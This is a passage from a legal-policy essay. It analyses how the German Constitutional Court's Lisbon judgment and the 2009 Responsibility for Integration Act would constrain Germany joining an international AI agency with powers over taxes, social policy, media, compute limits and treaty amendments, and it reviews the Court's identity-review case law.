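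Under the Lisbon judgment, Germany probably could not let the agency levy a chip tax without a ceiling. If AI took over much of the work that people do now, governments might have to tax chips instead of wages. The agency would then control one of Germany's main sources of revenue, even though the treaty's text had not changed. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum rate and collecting the tax themselves, as they did with the global minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large companies, which the Bundestag wrote into German law in 2023.

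Germany could not constitutionally accept an open-ended duty to share the profits of AI with other countries, even if the money came from the federal budget and no citizen or company owed the agency anything. If the treaty required Germany to pay a "fair share" and let the agency decide each year what was fair, the Bundestag would be committing to payments whose size it did not control. The Bundestag must keep enough room to decide on spending as well as taxes, and the Court's later judgments on the rescue of the euro ruled out mechanisms that can create incalculable burdens without the Bundestag's prior consent.

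A limited duty would be much easier to accept. Under Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states owe payments on oil, gas and minerals they extract from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The rate starts at 1% of the value of production after five years and rises to a maximum of 7%. Germany accepted this formula when it joined the convention in 1994, but pays nothing because it has no continental shelf that far out. A treaty on AI profits could similarly fix the percentage, define the profits and cap the total. The duty would then be stated openly, and the Bundestag could judge its cost before voting on the act of approval.

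### Social policy

According to paragraph 257, the principle of the social state obliges Germany to ensure a fair social order but leaves politicians wide freedom in choosing the means. The main fixed duty is to secure what people need for a life in dignity. In February 2010 the Court found the rates of basic income support unconstitutional because parliament had not calculated them transparently.

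Paragraph 259 keeps the fundamental decisions on social policy, and the main responsibility for minimum living standards, at national level.

The German Federal Constitutional Court applied this limit in paragraphs 392 to 400. The 53 Bundestag members who had filed a complaint feared that Germany would lose both the right and the practical ability to design its social security and labour market policy. Critics had long accused the EU of building a market at the expense of social protection. The court responded by pointing to EU rules on equal pay and working conditions and to a new clause that obliges the Union to consider employment and social protection in all its policies. It also cited cases in which the European Court of Justice had let governments restrict market freedoms to protect workers or the finances of social insurance. The German court concluded that the member states still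 had enough room to design these policies.

One of the cases it cites partly supports the critics. In the 2007 *Viking* case, a union had threatened to strike against a Finnish ferry company that wanted to re-register a ship in Estonia. The European Court of Justice recognised a right to strike, as the German judges note. But it also held that such a strike restricts the company's freedom to establish itself in another member state, so the union must have a good reason and act proportionately.

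The German judges were more cautious about social security for people who move between member states, where the EU can legislate by majority. Governments have an emergency brake here too, and in paragraph 400 the judges set the same condition for using it as in criminal law.

The complaint shows that the Court gives international bodies considerable freedom in this area as long as national parliaments can still choose their own policies. An agency that wanted to protect jobs from AI could still go too far. If it forbade companies to replace more than a tenth of their call-centre staff with AI in any year, it would be deciding whether workers, companies or customers bear the cost of automation. If it could set such quotas across the labour market, it would be taking fundamental decisions on social policy, and that power would be closed to the agency.

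Supporters of a common rule could answer that a country that slows automation on its own may lose business to countries that don't. This is a real cross-border problem, and the German judges mention protection against social dumping as an interest that EU law recognises. It justifies minimum standards better than quotas. For example, states could agree to make employers give workers a set period of notice before replacing them with AI. Germany has accepted many such duties under International Labour Organization conventions, which leave the Bundestag to write the labour law. A similar AI convention would need only an ordinary act of approval.

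Other bans on AI at work have little to do with saving jobs. The EU's AI Act forbids employers to use AI that infers their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An agency might likewise forbid companies to let an AI run a nuclear reactor without human supervision. This ban would keep some operators employed, but its purpose would be to protect people on both sides of a border. A power to impose such bans directly would be restricted, and the treaty would have to name the dangerous uses.

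Since 2017, German law has allowed authorities to decide on social benefits entirely by machine, unless something in the case calls for an official. Germany could accept a treaty duty to have an official check every refusal, because the Bundestag would still determine who receives benefits and how much. A sudden ban on automated decisions, imposed by the agency, would be harder to justify because it could delay payments to people with no other income, whom Germany would still have a constitutional duty to support. The treaty would need to phase in any such ban and exempt urgent payments.

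A general compute limit would also slow automation, but it would leave wages, pensions and retraining to the Bundestag, so the judgment's passages on social policy give no separate reason to object to it.

### Culture and the powers of the Länder

Paragraph 260 covers schools, family law, language, parts of the media, and the status of churches and other religious communities. The judges rely here on their disputed argument from shared culture.

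The Court dealt with family law in paragraph 369. The Lisbon Treaty lets the EU adopt measures on family law with cross-border implications, such as rules on which country's courts hear a divorce, if all the governments agree. The Court read this unanimity requirement as extra protection for the member states, not as a wider power over families. If the EU ever read the clause more broadly, it could use the clause only with the German parliament's approval.

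Family law is federal, but the Länder run the schools and make broadcasting law. They set common media rules in a treaty among themselves. In June 2025, their joint broadcasting commission drafted changes to bring the treaty into line with new EU rules on political advertising (Rundfunkkommission der Länder, 2025).

Article 23 of the Basic Law protects the exclusive powers of the Länder over schools, culture and broadcasting in EU matters. If an EU proposal mainly concerns any of these powers, a representative chosen by the Bundesrat acts for Germany in the Council.

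The Länder have less formal protection against a treaty outside the EU. Under an agreement reached at Lindau in 1957, the federal government seeks their consent before it concludes a treaty that affects their exclusive powers. In the same year, the Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's 1933 concordat with the Vatican still bound the country under international law, but that the Federation could not make Lower Saxony follow its school provisions. An AI treaty with rules for schools could likewise put Germany in breach if one of the Länder refused to change its school law.

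### The European Media Freedom Act

The Länder tested their position against the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that protects editors from political interference and sets common rules on matters such as media mergers. The European Commission proposed it on 16 September 2022 as an internal market measure.

The Länder had objected before they saw the text of the European Media Freedom Act. Ukrow (2022), in *Federal Council adopts position on proposed European Media Freedom Act*, reports that in March the Bundesrat asked for rules tailored to each part of the media instead of full harmonisation. The Bundesrat also wanted the federal government to give its view special weight under Article 23, as the government noted in its reply (Bundesregierung, 2022). In October the Rundfunkkommission der Länder, in its *Beschluss der Rundfunkkommission zum European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2022),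 called the proposal an intervention in the core of national media law that exceeded the EU's powers.

On 25 November 2022 the German Bundesrat unanimously adopted a formal objection to the Commission's proposal on media, using the Lisbon Treaty's procedure for national parliaments. Its *Reasoned opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2022) supports free and diverse media but denies that a legitimate aim gives the EU the power to legislate. The Commission had relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows harmonisation for the internal market. The Bundesrat replied that newspapers and radio mostly serve local or regional audiences, and that rules on media mergers protect the range of opinions, not the market. It therefore considered the proposal a matter of culture, where Article 167 of the same treaty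 forbids the EU to harmonise national law.

The Bundesrat also raised a practical concern that a single European standard might favour large media groups that can compete with American companies, at the expense of small regional publishers. It added that most member states already had effective rules, so the EU could deal with the exceptions individually.

The opinion cites paragraph 305 of the Lisbon judgment, but on a point of procedure. The Bundesrat wanted to use a subsidiarity complaint, which concerns whether the EU should act, to argue that the EU had no power to act at all. Its argument about culture relied mainly on the EU treaties. This made sense because the Commission is bound by those treaties but not by the German constitution.

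The complaint did not force the Commission to review its proposal, because that takes a third of the national parliaments' votes and too few parliaments objected. The EU adopted the act on 11 April 2024, and most of it has applied since August 2025. The final text still lets member states keep stricter or more detailed rules in several fields if these protect the media better.

Hungary, using arguments much like those of the Bundesrat, asked the European Court of Justice to annul the whole European Media Freedom Act or, failing that, certain provisions (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 July 2024*, 2024). According to the University of Edinburgh's *Hungary’s legal challenge*, Hungary argues that media regulation belongs to the member states and that Article 114 is no legal basis for the act. *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges*, by the campaign group Liberties,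 calls this position legally dubious and says no other EU country took it. In May 2026, Cole's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* listed the case without a judgment. The act is in use in the meantime, and on 21 May the court ruled on the date from which Article 3 applies (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit concerning temporal scope of Article 3 of European Media Freedom Act*).

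The dispute is a weak test of the Lisbon limits because nobody obtained a ruling on them from the German Constitutional Court. It still supports Grimm's warning about powers defined by a goal, since the EU used its power over the market to reach part of a subject the Länder regard as culture.

### What models may say

People ask chatbots about political parties, wars and history, so rules on the answers can shape public debate much as media law does. Governments disagree about such rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, while the American constitution generally protects it as free speech. A standard that the United States and China could both accept might not suit German law or German voters.

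An AI agency's power to decide how models must answer political and historical questions would probably be closed. Paragraph 249 lists the regulation of free expression among the essential areas of democratic life, and the agency's rules would shape the debate in which voters judge their government. Even an ordinary treaty duty would have to respect the ban on censorship in Article 5 of the Basic Law. Narrower rules could count as restricted, such as a duty to label AI-generated videos, which cross borders within seconds and may be mistaken for real ones in any country.

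Rules on training data in national languages are less sensitive, but they still involve a cultural choice. If the agency required every large model to be trained on a minimum share of text in each member's language, this might help speakers of Danish or Sorbian, but the agency would be deciding how much support each language deserves. Germany could agree to promote its languages under an ordinary treaty. The Lisbon judgment would restrict a power to fix the shares directly, and the agency would struggle to show that cross-border coordination requires it. A rule against including instructions for making nerve gas in training data is easier to defend, because it applies to the same content in every language.

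The agency would have the weakest case for regulating chatbots in schools. Whether children in Bremen write essays with a chatbot has almost no effect on people in other countries, and the court treats curricula and the content of teaching as fundamental political decisions in paragraph 260. In practice, the agency could not be given a power to ban chatbots from lessons or require them, because such a power could hardly ever meet the test of cross-border need. Product rules such as the AI Act's requirements for software that grades pupils are different, because they leave the Länder free to decide whether schools use such software and what they teach.

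The EU may not harmonise school curricula, but its other laws can still affect teaching. In April 2026 the European Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that restricted minors' access to content about homosexuality and gender identity. Cole reports that one of the provisions that broke EU rules on services and fundamental rights concerned sex education in schools. An AI agency with a mandate to protect children could affect teaching in a similar way, so a treaty should expressly exclude the content of education.

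Rules limited to dangerous capabilities mostly avoid the cultural area. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous in any language, and no country's traditions call for allowing it. The harm can also spread across borders, which meets the test in paragraph 251. Germany could use an ordinary act of approval to accept a duty to keep such models off the market. If the agency itself could forbid a company to release one, that power would be restricted for the same reasons as the power to order a shutdown.

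An agency's effect on political speech would depend largely on the definition of "dangerous". OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risks, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, although the company later dropped persuasion from the list. If an agency classed persuasive writing as a dangerous capability, it could restrict models that write good campaign speeches, and would then be regulating political speech. Negotiators could prevent this by listing the dangerous capabilities in the treaty and leaving persuasion out.

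## Integration responsibility and later changes to an agency's rules

If an agency's rules can change without a new treaty, it could stay out of every reserved area when Germany joins and still enter one later. The Lisbon Treaty raised the same problem, which is why the judges delayed Germany's ratification. Their solution is a duty called integration responsibility (*Integrationsverantwortung*), which requires the Bundestag and the Bundesrat to decide on a transfer of powers when Germany makes it and again when anyone proposes to extend it.

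### How an approved treaty can grow

Governments usually negotiate a treaty change, and national parliaments then accept or reject it. In paragraph 242, the German Federal Constitutional Court treats this parliamentary approval as the normal guarantee of parliament's role in foreign affairs. The Lisbon Treaty contains several procedures that can bypass it. Under a simplified revision procedure, the heads of state or government can rewrite the rules on the Union's internal policies, and national law determines whether each parliament has a say. The passerelle clauses allow majority voting to replace unanimity, and the flexibility clause allows the Union to fill gaps in its powers.

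A passerelle clause can remove a country's veto without giving the Union power over any new subject. Suppose the Bundestag approved the treaty knowing that Germany could veto any European environmental tax. If the governments later switch these taxes to majority voting, the others can impose one that Germany opposes. The switch needs every government's agreement, so a German minister could prevent it. Once the minister has agreed, however, a newly elected Bundestag cannot restore the veto.

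Where the ban on blanket authorisations permits such a clause, Germany must add safeguards in its own law. The basic safeguard, set out in paragraph 243, is that every change to the wording of the EU treaties, however minor, needs a German statute. The safeguards bind only German officials, so if a minister ignored them, the vote would probably still count in Brussels.

### Statute, vote or instruction

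Paragraphs 412 to 419 set out what Germany must do before its representative may agree to a change. Simplified treaty amendments, new areas of crime and each use of the flexibility clause require a statute. So do the general passerelle clause, which covers most of the Union's policies, and the one for family law. The EU treaties let any national parliament block any use of these two clauses within six months, but the Court did not think this was enough. A right to object is weaker than a requirement to consent, because the change goes through if a parliament does nothing.

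The remaining passerelle clauses, such as those on foreign policy and the environment, require only an ordinary vote in the Bundestag and sometimes one in the Bundesrat. The judges accepted this lighter procedure because the treaty specifies the subjects of these clauses precisely enough. The emergency brakes in criminal law and social security need only an instruction to the German representative.

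The Court also held in paragraph 413 that parliament may not consent by staying silent or approve future changes in the abstract before seeing them. The judges reasoned that parliament stays responsible for a treaty after approving it. Unlike silence, a recorded vote also shows citizens which parties supported a change.

The Strengthening Act of 2008 failed these tests. In many fields, for example, it let the Bundestag decide whether to block a passerelle only if the Bundesrat did not object. A 2006 agreement between the Bundestag and the government could not fill the gaps, partly because its legal status was unclear.

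### The Responsibility for Integration Act

The Bundestag passed the replacement, the *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz* (Responsibility for Integration Act), on 8 September 2009, ten weeks after the judgment. The act follows the Court's list closely.

| Section | What the EU wants to do | What has to happen in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any step the Act covers | Both chambers decide in time for the EU's deadlines |
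| 2 | Amend the treaties by the simplified procedure | Statute |
| 3 | Change the EU's sources of revenue, its election rules or citizens' rights, or join the European Convention on Human Rights | Statute |
| 3(3) | Create a common defence | Bundestag vote before the leaders decide, then a statute |
| 4 | Use the general or the family law passerelle | Statute |
| 5 and 6 | Use a passerelle for foreign policy, the long-term budget, parts of social policy, the environment or cooperation among some member states | Bundestag vote, in some fields also a Bundesrat vote |
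| 7 | Add areas of crime, extend the European Public Prosecutor's powers or change the European Investment Bank's statute | Statute |
| 8 | Use the flexibility clause | Statute |
| 9 | Pass a law that is subject to an emergency brake | The representative must use the brake if instructed |
| 10 | Use a passerelle that national parliaments may block | Rules for exercising this right |
| 11 and 12 | Pass a law that may breach subsidiarity | Formal objection or lawsuit; a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force a lawsuit |
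| 13 | Any step the Act covers | The government informs both chambers early and continuously |

For most of these decisions, the German representative must vote against the proposal until the required statute or parliamentary approval is in place, and may not abstain. Under Section 13, the government also has two weeks after forwarding a proposal to explain what it would mean for the EU treaties and whether it is necessary.

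The Act applies only to "matters concerning the European Union", so it would not cover a worldwide AI agency. The duty behind it is wider, and Huber (2017), in *Die Integrationsverantwortung von Bundestag und Bundesregierung*, also applies it to transfers under Article 24(1), which Germany would use for an agency outside the EU. Huber also points to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the rescue fund that the euro countries founded by a separate treaty. The Court required the Bundestag to approve each large commitment of German money to such funds. Parliament would therefore probably have to write a separate, similar law for an AI agency and pass it together with the act of approval.

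### What parliament has used it for

Parliament had passed at least eight statutes under the Act by the end of 2023. The official legislation statistics do not count them separately. Some dealt with major decisions:

- In March 2011 the European Council agreed on a treaty amendment to permit the euro rescue fund. The German government introduced its bill a year later, the Bundestag passed it in June 2012, and the Federal President signed it that September.
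- In December 2020 the EU governments allowed the Union to borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic. Both German chambers approved this in March 2021, and the statute followed in April.
- In July 2018 the EU governments changed the rules for European elections, partly to require a minimum share of the vote for seats in large countries. Germany took five years to approve the change, which needed two-thirds majorities.

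The new area of crime for sanctions violations went through fastest, reaching the Bundesrat less than three weeks after the Bundestag received the bill.

Other statutes dealt with minor matters. Under section 8, the German parliament had to legislate before the EU could make the electronic edition of its Official Journal legally binding, deposit its historical archives in Florence, and let Albania and Serbia observe the work of its fundamental rights agency. Britain had a similar rule from 2011 until it left the EU, and its parliament also passed acts for all three measures.

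By contrast, the German rules on the general passerelle went unused, because EU governments did not use that clause in the treaty's first fifteen years. The German requirement may have discouraged them, but every government can veto its use, so disagreement among the governments explains this at least as well.

### Too slow, or only a formality

Critics complain that the procedure slows Europe down. The regulation on the Official Journal took almost two years from proposal to adoption, although hardly anyone objected to it, probably partly because it had to wait for national statutes. On the larger decisions, Germany was seldom the only country causing a delay. Austria and Poland approved the pandemic borrowing after Germany, and Spain had still not approved the election rules when Germany did. The sanctions case shows that parliament can act within weeks if the government wants it to.

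The complaint that the procedure has become routine is harder to answer. On the day of the judgment, government representatives in Karlsruhe predicted that it would hardly matter in practice. A review after one year, *Bundestag und Europapolitik nach Lissabon* (2010), found a mixed record. The Bundestag had become more active on Europe, but the review could not establish whether the new laws had caused this or the judgment had simply made members more aware of their role.

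Huber also calls the record mixed. Party interests sometimes work against the duty, and the parties' positions on Europe are vaguer than those on motorway tolls or taxes. The media do not present European questions in a way that voters can follow, and voters do not demand that they do. Huber still argues that the criticism of the Court's doctrine fails, and that parliament serves Europe by exercising its responsibility openly. He was a judge in the Second Senate when he wrote this, so he was defending his own court's case law.

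A veto can matter even if parliament never uses it, because a minister who needs a majority in Berlin has a reason to consult members before negotiating. This only works if members learn about the negotiations in time. The flexibility clause should still have an exception for trivial measures, since debates about archives in Florence do little for democracy.

### The naval mission Sophia

The EU prepared its naval mission against people smugglers, later named Sophia, in spring 2015. The German government had the draft of the crisis management concept, which set out the operation's aims, by 30 April. Members of the Green parliamentary group asked for it but did not get it. The EU Council approved the concept on 18 May. Three days later, the Foreign Office let members of three committees read it in the Bundestag's secure document room.

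The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal Government should have notified Parliament as early as possible* (2022) summarises the judgment of 26 October 2022, which found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights under Article 23(2) of the Basic Law. The government should have passed on the draft concept as soon as it received it. It should also have sent the draft to the whole Bundestag in a form open to the public, because citizens can follow and criticise a decision only if the debate about it is public. The Bundestag approved sending the German navy in October 2015, by 449 of 568 votes, but by then it could no longer influence the concept.

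The government also lost over a second document, a letter about migration that the Turkish prime minister had sent to the EU's heads of government. The government had refused to hand it over on the grounds that it was personal correspondence with the chancellor, and the judges found that reason insufficient. The government may withhold information to protect its internal deliberations and the security of the state, but it must tell the Bundestag that it is doing so and why, so that members can decide whether to sue.

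*Mehr Parlament in der Außenpolitik und mehr Außenpolitik im Parlament* (commentary, Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that the ruling forces the government to reverse its practice. Before the ruling, the government had not accepted that these information rights covered the EU's foreign and security policy.

Whether integration responsibility applies to an AI agency depends largely on whether the agency counts as an EU matter. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the duty also covers treaties outside EU law that supplement it or have close ties to it. Signs of such ties include EU institutions driving the project, EU legislation implementing it, and membership limited to EU states. An agency led by the United States and China would lack the last of these signs. It could still count as an EU matter if the EU implemented the agency's compute limits by amending the AI Act and used its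 AI Office to check compliance.

Otherwise the ordinary rules of foreign policy apply, which favour the government and give the Bundestag no comparable right to early drafts. A German law on the agency should therefore grant that right. It should also cover secret evidence, because an agency that lowers a limit after discovering a dangerous capability may not want to publish what it found. In the Sophia case, the judges did not decide whether secrecy could have justified classifying the concept, but they held that even a classified version should have gone to all members.

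### Why a compute limit ages

A compute limit restricts how much calculation goes into a model, but the harm depends on what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model can do more with the same amount of calculation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

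California's law on advanced AI uses that number as a threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported the law in September 2025. By June 2026 the company was recommending 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that capable models can fall below the higher threshold and that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on training methods.

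backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a strong model needs less hardware than expected, a cluster too small for inspectors to watch may soon be enough to train one. Another user replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has some margin, since its ban starts at 10²⁴, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. But any fixed number loses its effect if methods keep improving.

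Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year. A compute limit that starts at *L* then has to fall to *L*/*gᵗ* after *t* years to stop models with the same capability. If *g* is 3, for illustration, a limit of 10²⁴ has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The true rate may be higher.

An agency that began by limiting compute might also later want to limit pretraining loss, test results or some mixture of these. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on it. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss gains made there.

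### Three ways to write the limit

| Design | New German law for each change? | Likely time in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed in the treaty | Yes, a new act of approval | Three weeks at best, often more than a year |
| Range set by the treaty | No, as long as the limit stays in the range | Days or weeks for a government regulation |
| Unrestricted discretion | Not under the treaty; the Basic Law would probably require a vote or a statute | Days for a vote, longer for a statute |

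**A fixed limit** is the safest design constitutionally but the worst technically. Lowering it requires a treaty amendment, which the Bundestag would have to approve through a new act. Judging by the sanctions case, this could take three weeks after the government introduces a bill. But governments must first negotiate the amendment, and other countries must also ratify it. If this takes two years and *g* is 3, the new limit will be nine times too high when it takes effect.

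The bill might also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The Bundestag's *Statistik zur Gesetzgebung* (2026) shows that 120 of the government's 360 bills in the 2021–2025 term never became law, compared with 49 of 489 in the previous term. The coalition collapsed in November 2024, and unfinished bills lapse when a term ends.

The treaty could avoid most of these delays by letting the agency set any limit within a range, such as 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, if the Bundestag approves the whole range at the start. Germany already does something similar with the European agreement on transporting dangerous goods by road, whose technical annexes change every two years. A statute authorises the transport ministry to put these changes into force by regulation. Article 80 of the Basic Law allows this if the statute specifies the content, purpose and extent of the authorisation.

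Opponents could object that parliament would be approving future changes in the abstract, which paragraph 413 forbids. But the Bundestag would know the strictest possible limit when it voted, and the Court itself set a lower requirement for passerelle clauses whose subject the treaty had already defined precisely. The objection is still partly valid, since nobody can know in advance how much harm a ban at 10²³ will do. In five years, that much compute might train a model that hospitals and small companies depend on. An expiry date would address this by making the Bundestag reconsider the range.

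A wider range lasts longer. At *g* = 3, a tenfold range lasts 2.1 years and a hundredfold range lasts 4.2 years, slightly longer than a Bundestag's four-year term. With a hundredfold range, each newly elected Bundestag could decide once on the next range. But the lower end of a hundredfold range would be 10²² FLOP, low enough to restrict university laboratories too.

If the treaty only obliges Germany to enforce the current limit, an ordinary act of approval can authorize a range of limits. If the limit binds companies directly, the power to change it is restricted, and the treaty should fix the unit of measurement as well as the numbers. Switching from compute to loss would then need a new statute. Criminal penalties would need the separate safeguards that German law requires for any offence whose threshold can change.

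An agency with **unrestricted discretion** could choose any limit and any measure at any time. If its decisions bound German companies directly, this would be a blanket authorisation, and Germany could not grant the power. If they bound only the German state, the answer is less certain, because the Bundestag could still breach the treaty by refusing to change German law. The Court's doubts about the CETA committees suggest that it would examine even this version closely.

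Under the 2009 Act, parliament controls how Germany's representative votes in the EU. As an ordinary party to the draft by Scher and colleagues, Germany would have no such vote, so a German law could not provide the same protection. Negotiators could give Germany a right to object instead. Some technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention take effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If an AI treaty worked this way, German law could require the government to object to every change the Bundestag had not approved, so that the Bundestag's silence would count as a refusal, as it does under the 2009 Act.

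A Bundestag vote might be enough to change a number in the agency's rules, but adding a new measure or subject would need a statute. The Bundestag can hold such votes quickly. In July 2015 it interrupted its summer break to vote on opening talks about a new ESM loan to Greece, four days after the euro countries' leaders reached an agreement.

Even the four days the Bundestag took over Greece may be too long if the agency has found a dangerous training method. Germany could accept the draft treaty's immediate 30-day changes as long as they stay within an approved range. An emergency limit outside that range could be modeled on the exception for urgent troop deployments. A German regulator could enforce the limit provisionally, and it would lapse after 30 days unless the Bundestag approved it. No court has applied that exception to anything other than soldiers, but the Bundestag would have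 30 days to decide instead of four.

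## Identity review and how the Court could stop a transfer

A law that requires the Bundestag to vote on an agency's rules offers no protection if the Bundestag approves the transfer of a power that the Basic Law does not let it give away. Only the Constitutional Court can then stop the transfer. In paragraphs 240 and 241 of the Lisbon judgment, the Court describes how it would do so through identity review, its check on whether an act respects the core of the German constitution.

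### What the judges compare

In identity review, the German Federal Constitutional Court checks whether an act of an EU institution violates the principles of Articles 1 and 20 of the Basic Law, which the eternity clause protects. It applies the same standard to a German act of approval before ratification. An act that violates human dignity fails even if the EU treaties expressly allow it, because the German parliament could never have transferred a power to violate dignity.

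Ultra vires review compares the act with the treaties instead. In 2020, for example, the Court ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers with a programme of government bond purchases (PSPP), although it found no violation of constitutional identity.

If an act fails either review, the Court can declare it inapplicable in Germany. German authorities and courts must then disregard the act, but it stays in force in the other member states.

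Only the Constitutional Court may make this finding. If every local court could set EU law aside on its own reading of the constitution, the same rule might apply in Hamburg but not in Munich. The judges took the idea from Article 100(1) of the Basic Law, which requires an ordinary court that considers a statute unconstitutional to refer it to the Constitutional Court.

Paragraph 241 lists five proceedings in which the question can come up: a constitutional complaint, a dispute between organs of the state, a dispute between the Federation and the Länder, a referral from another court, and an application for abstract review of a statute. Parliament could also create a special procedure but has not done so.

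Transferring a power in one of the five reserved areas does not necessarily violate constitutional identity. The eternity clause protects principles rather than subject areas, and a transfer violates the principle of democracy only if it reaches the core of that principle. Criminal law is one of the reserved areas, yet the Lisbon judges let the EU harmonise parts of it because the Bundestag kept enough room for its own decisions. In the 2015 extradition case, which also concerned criminal justice, the judges objected only to how a German court had applied the EU rules on extradition, not to the existence of those rules.

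### The extradition order of 2015

In 1992 a court in Florence sentenced an American citizen to 30 years in prison for importing and possessing cocaine and belonging to a criminal organisation. He was not at the trial and later said he had not known about it. German police arrested him in 2014 under a European arrest warrant, which EU states must normally carry out without re-examining the case. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) describes what happened next.

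The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf asked Italy to guarantee the man a full retrial in his presence. The Florence prosecutor replied that he could apply within 30 days for permission to lodge a late appeal, and that a new trial would follow "should the application be granted". The man objected that Italian appeal courts normally decide from the file and rarely hear new evidence. He also argued that an older rule might still apply, requiring him to prove that he had not known about the trial. The Düsseldorf court allowed the extradition in November 2014, reasoning that new evidence on appeal was "in any case not impossible".

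The Constitutional Court suspended the extradition that same month and extended the suspension twice. In December 2015 it ruled for the man. It reasoned from the guilt principle, which it derives from human dignity. A court can establish personal guilt only if it finds out what happened and hears the accused. Someone convicted without their knowledge must therefore get a real chance to present evidence afterwards. German authorities may not help another state violate human dignity, so a German court must investigate if the person gives concrete reasons to doubt they will get this chance.

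EU states normally have to trust each other's courts, and the federal prosecutor general had defended the Düsseldorf decision on that ground. The judges agreed that Italy generally deserves this trust, but held that specific facts can shake it. They reversed the decision and sent the case back to Düsseldorf, where the lower court could still have allowed the extradition after a proper investigation.

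Oddly, the judges then found that EU law already required the same thing, because the rules on the arrest warrant give a person in this position the right to a retrial or appeal with fresh evidence. They therefore saw "no need for limiting the precedence" of EU law. They thought the point too obvious to refer to the European Court of Justice, although that court had ruled in 2013, in the *Melloni* case, that Spain could not use its constitution to add conditions to an arrest warrant.

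Critics asked why the judges had used identity review, since if EU law led to the same outcome, the Düsseldorf court had simply misapplied it. Völkerrechtsblog noted that EU law would not have stopped the lower court from investigating, and reported that others accused the judges of setting off a "constitutional identity bomb". Sarmiento (2016) observed in *Awakenings* that the Court had never applied this review to a case that EU law governed completely.

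The criticism is right about the result, but the judges had a procedural reason for using identity review. Since 1986 the Court had refused to hear complaints based on German fundamental rights where EU law left Germany no choice, as long as the EU generally protected such rights well enough. Identity review let it hear such a complaint anyway. In November 2019 the Court began to apply the EU's own fundamental rights in these cases, and in December 2020 it used them to overturn two decisions allowing extraditions to Romania, where prison conditions were poor. A case like the one in 2015 would probably not need identity review today.

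### How often the Court has found a violation

In the ten leading cases below, the Court found one violation of constitutional identity, and a German court had committed it. The Court has never declared an EU act inapplicable on this ground.

| Year | What the complainants attacked | Result on constitutional identity |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The Lisbon Treaty | No violation by the treaty |
| 2012 and 2014 | The euro rescue fund (ESM) | No violation, on conditions |
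| 2015 | A German decision to extradite a man to Italy | Violation |
| 2016 | The European Central Bank's plan to buy bonds of states in crisis | No violation |
| 2019 | European banking supervision | No violation |
| 2020 | The European Central Bank's PSPP programme | No violation |
| 2022 | Provisional application of CETA | No violation for the time being |
| 2022 | EU borrowing after the pandemic | No violation |
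| 2024 | EU election law | Inadmissible |
| 2025 | An EU Court ruling on church employment | Inadmissible |

The table leaves out routine dismissals. Gross (2024), in *Constitutional Law*, counts several complaints against parliamentary decisions on Europe that the Court rejected in 2022 and 2023 alone.

The 2024 case concerned a rule that large member states must exclude parties with less than 2% of the vote from the European Parliament. The Court had struck down similar German thresholds of 5% in 2011 and 3% in 2014, because they meant some votes had no effect, without a good enough reason. Die Partei, a satirical party, relied on those rulings. It won 1.9% in the European election of June 2024, four months after the decision, which would have been too little for a seat under the new threshold.

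This time the threshold came from EU law, so the judges checked only whether the EU had exceeded its powers or violated constitutional identity. They gave the EU legislature wide discretion and found that the party had not shown even a possible violation of the core of democracy (Knecht 2025, *Breaking with Lisbon*). The result surprised few lawyers, and Sauer, an expert whom the Bundestag consulted, had advised that approving the rule raised no identity problem. This matters for an AI agency because, as the comparison with 2011 and 2014 shows, the same restriction on voting can violate the Basic Law when the Bundestag enacts it but survive when an international body does.

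Knecht sees a larger change in the Court's reasoning. In 2009 the judges traced the EU's legitimacy to the peoples of the member states. In 2024 they also accepted the European Parliament as a representative of the EU's citizens, and they interpreted integration responsibility to include a duty to help EU institutions work well. If Knecht is right, the Court has become friendlier to the EU, but much of that change would not apply to an AI agency without an elected parliament.

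The 2025 case began in 2012, when Vera Egenberger, who did not belong to a church, applied to a Protestant organisation for a job that required church membership (Siebold 2025, *Holy Orders or Higher Law?*). The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that courts must be able to review such requirements, and Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided in her favour. The organisation asked the Constitutional Court to disregard the European ruling, arguing that it exceeded the EU's powers and violated constitutional identity.

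According to Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025), the judges refused to consider the identity claim because an organisation has neither a right to vote nor human dignity. They did examine whether the European ruling exceeded the EU's powers, since the organisation could connect that argument to its own religious freedom, and decided that the ruling did not. The organisation still won because the Labour Court had overlooked how much room EU law left for German rights. The Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025) notes that German fundamental rights still apply where EU law leaves such room.

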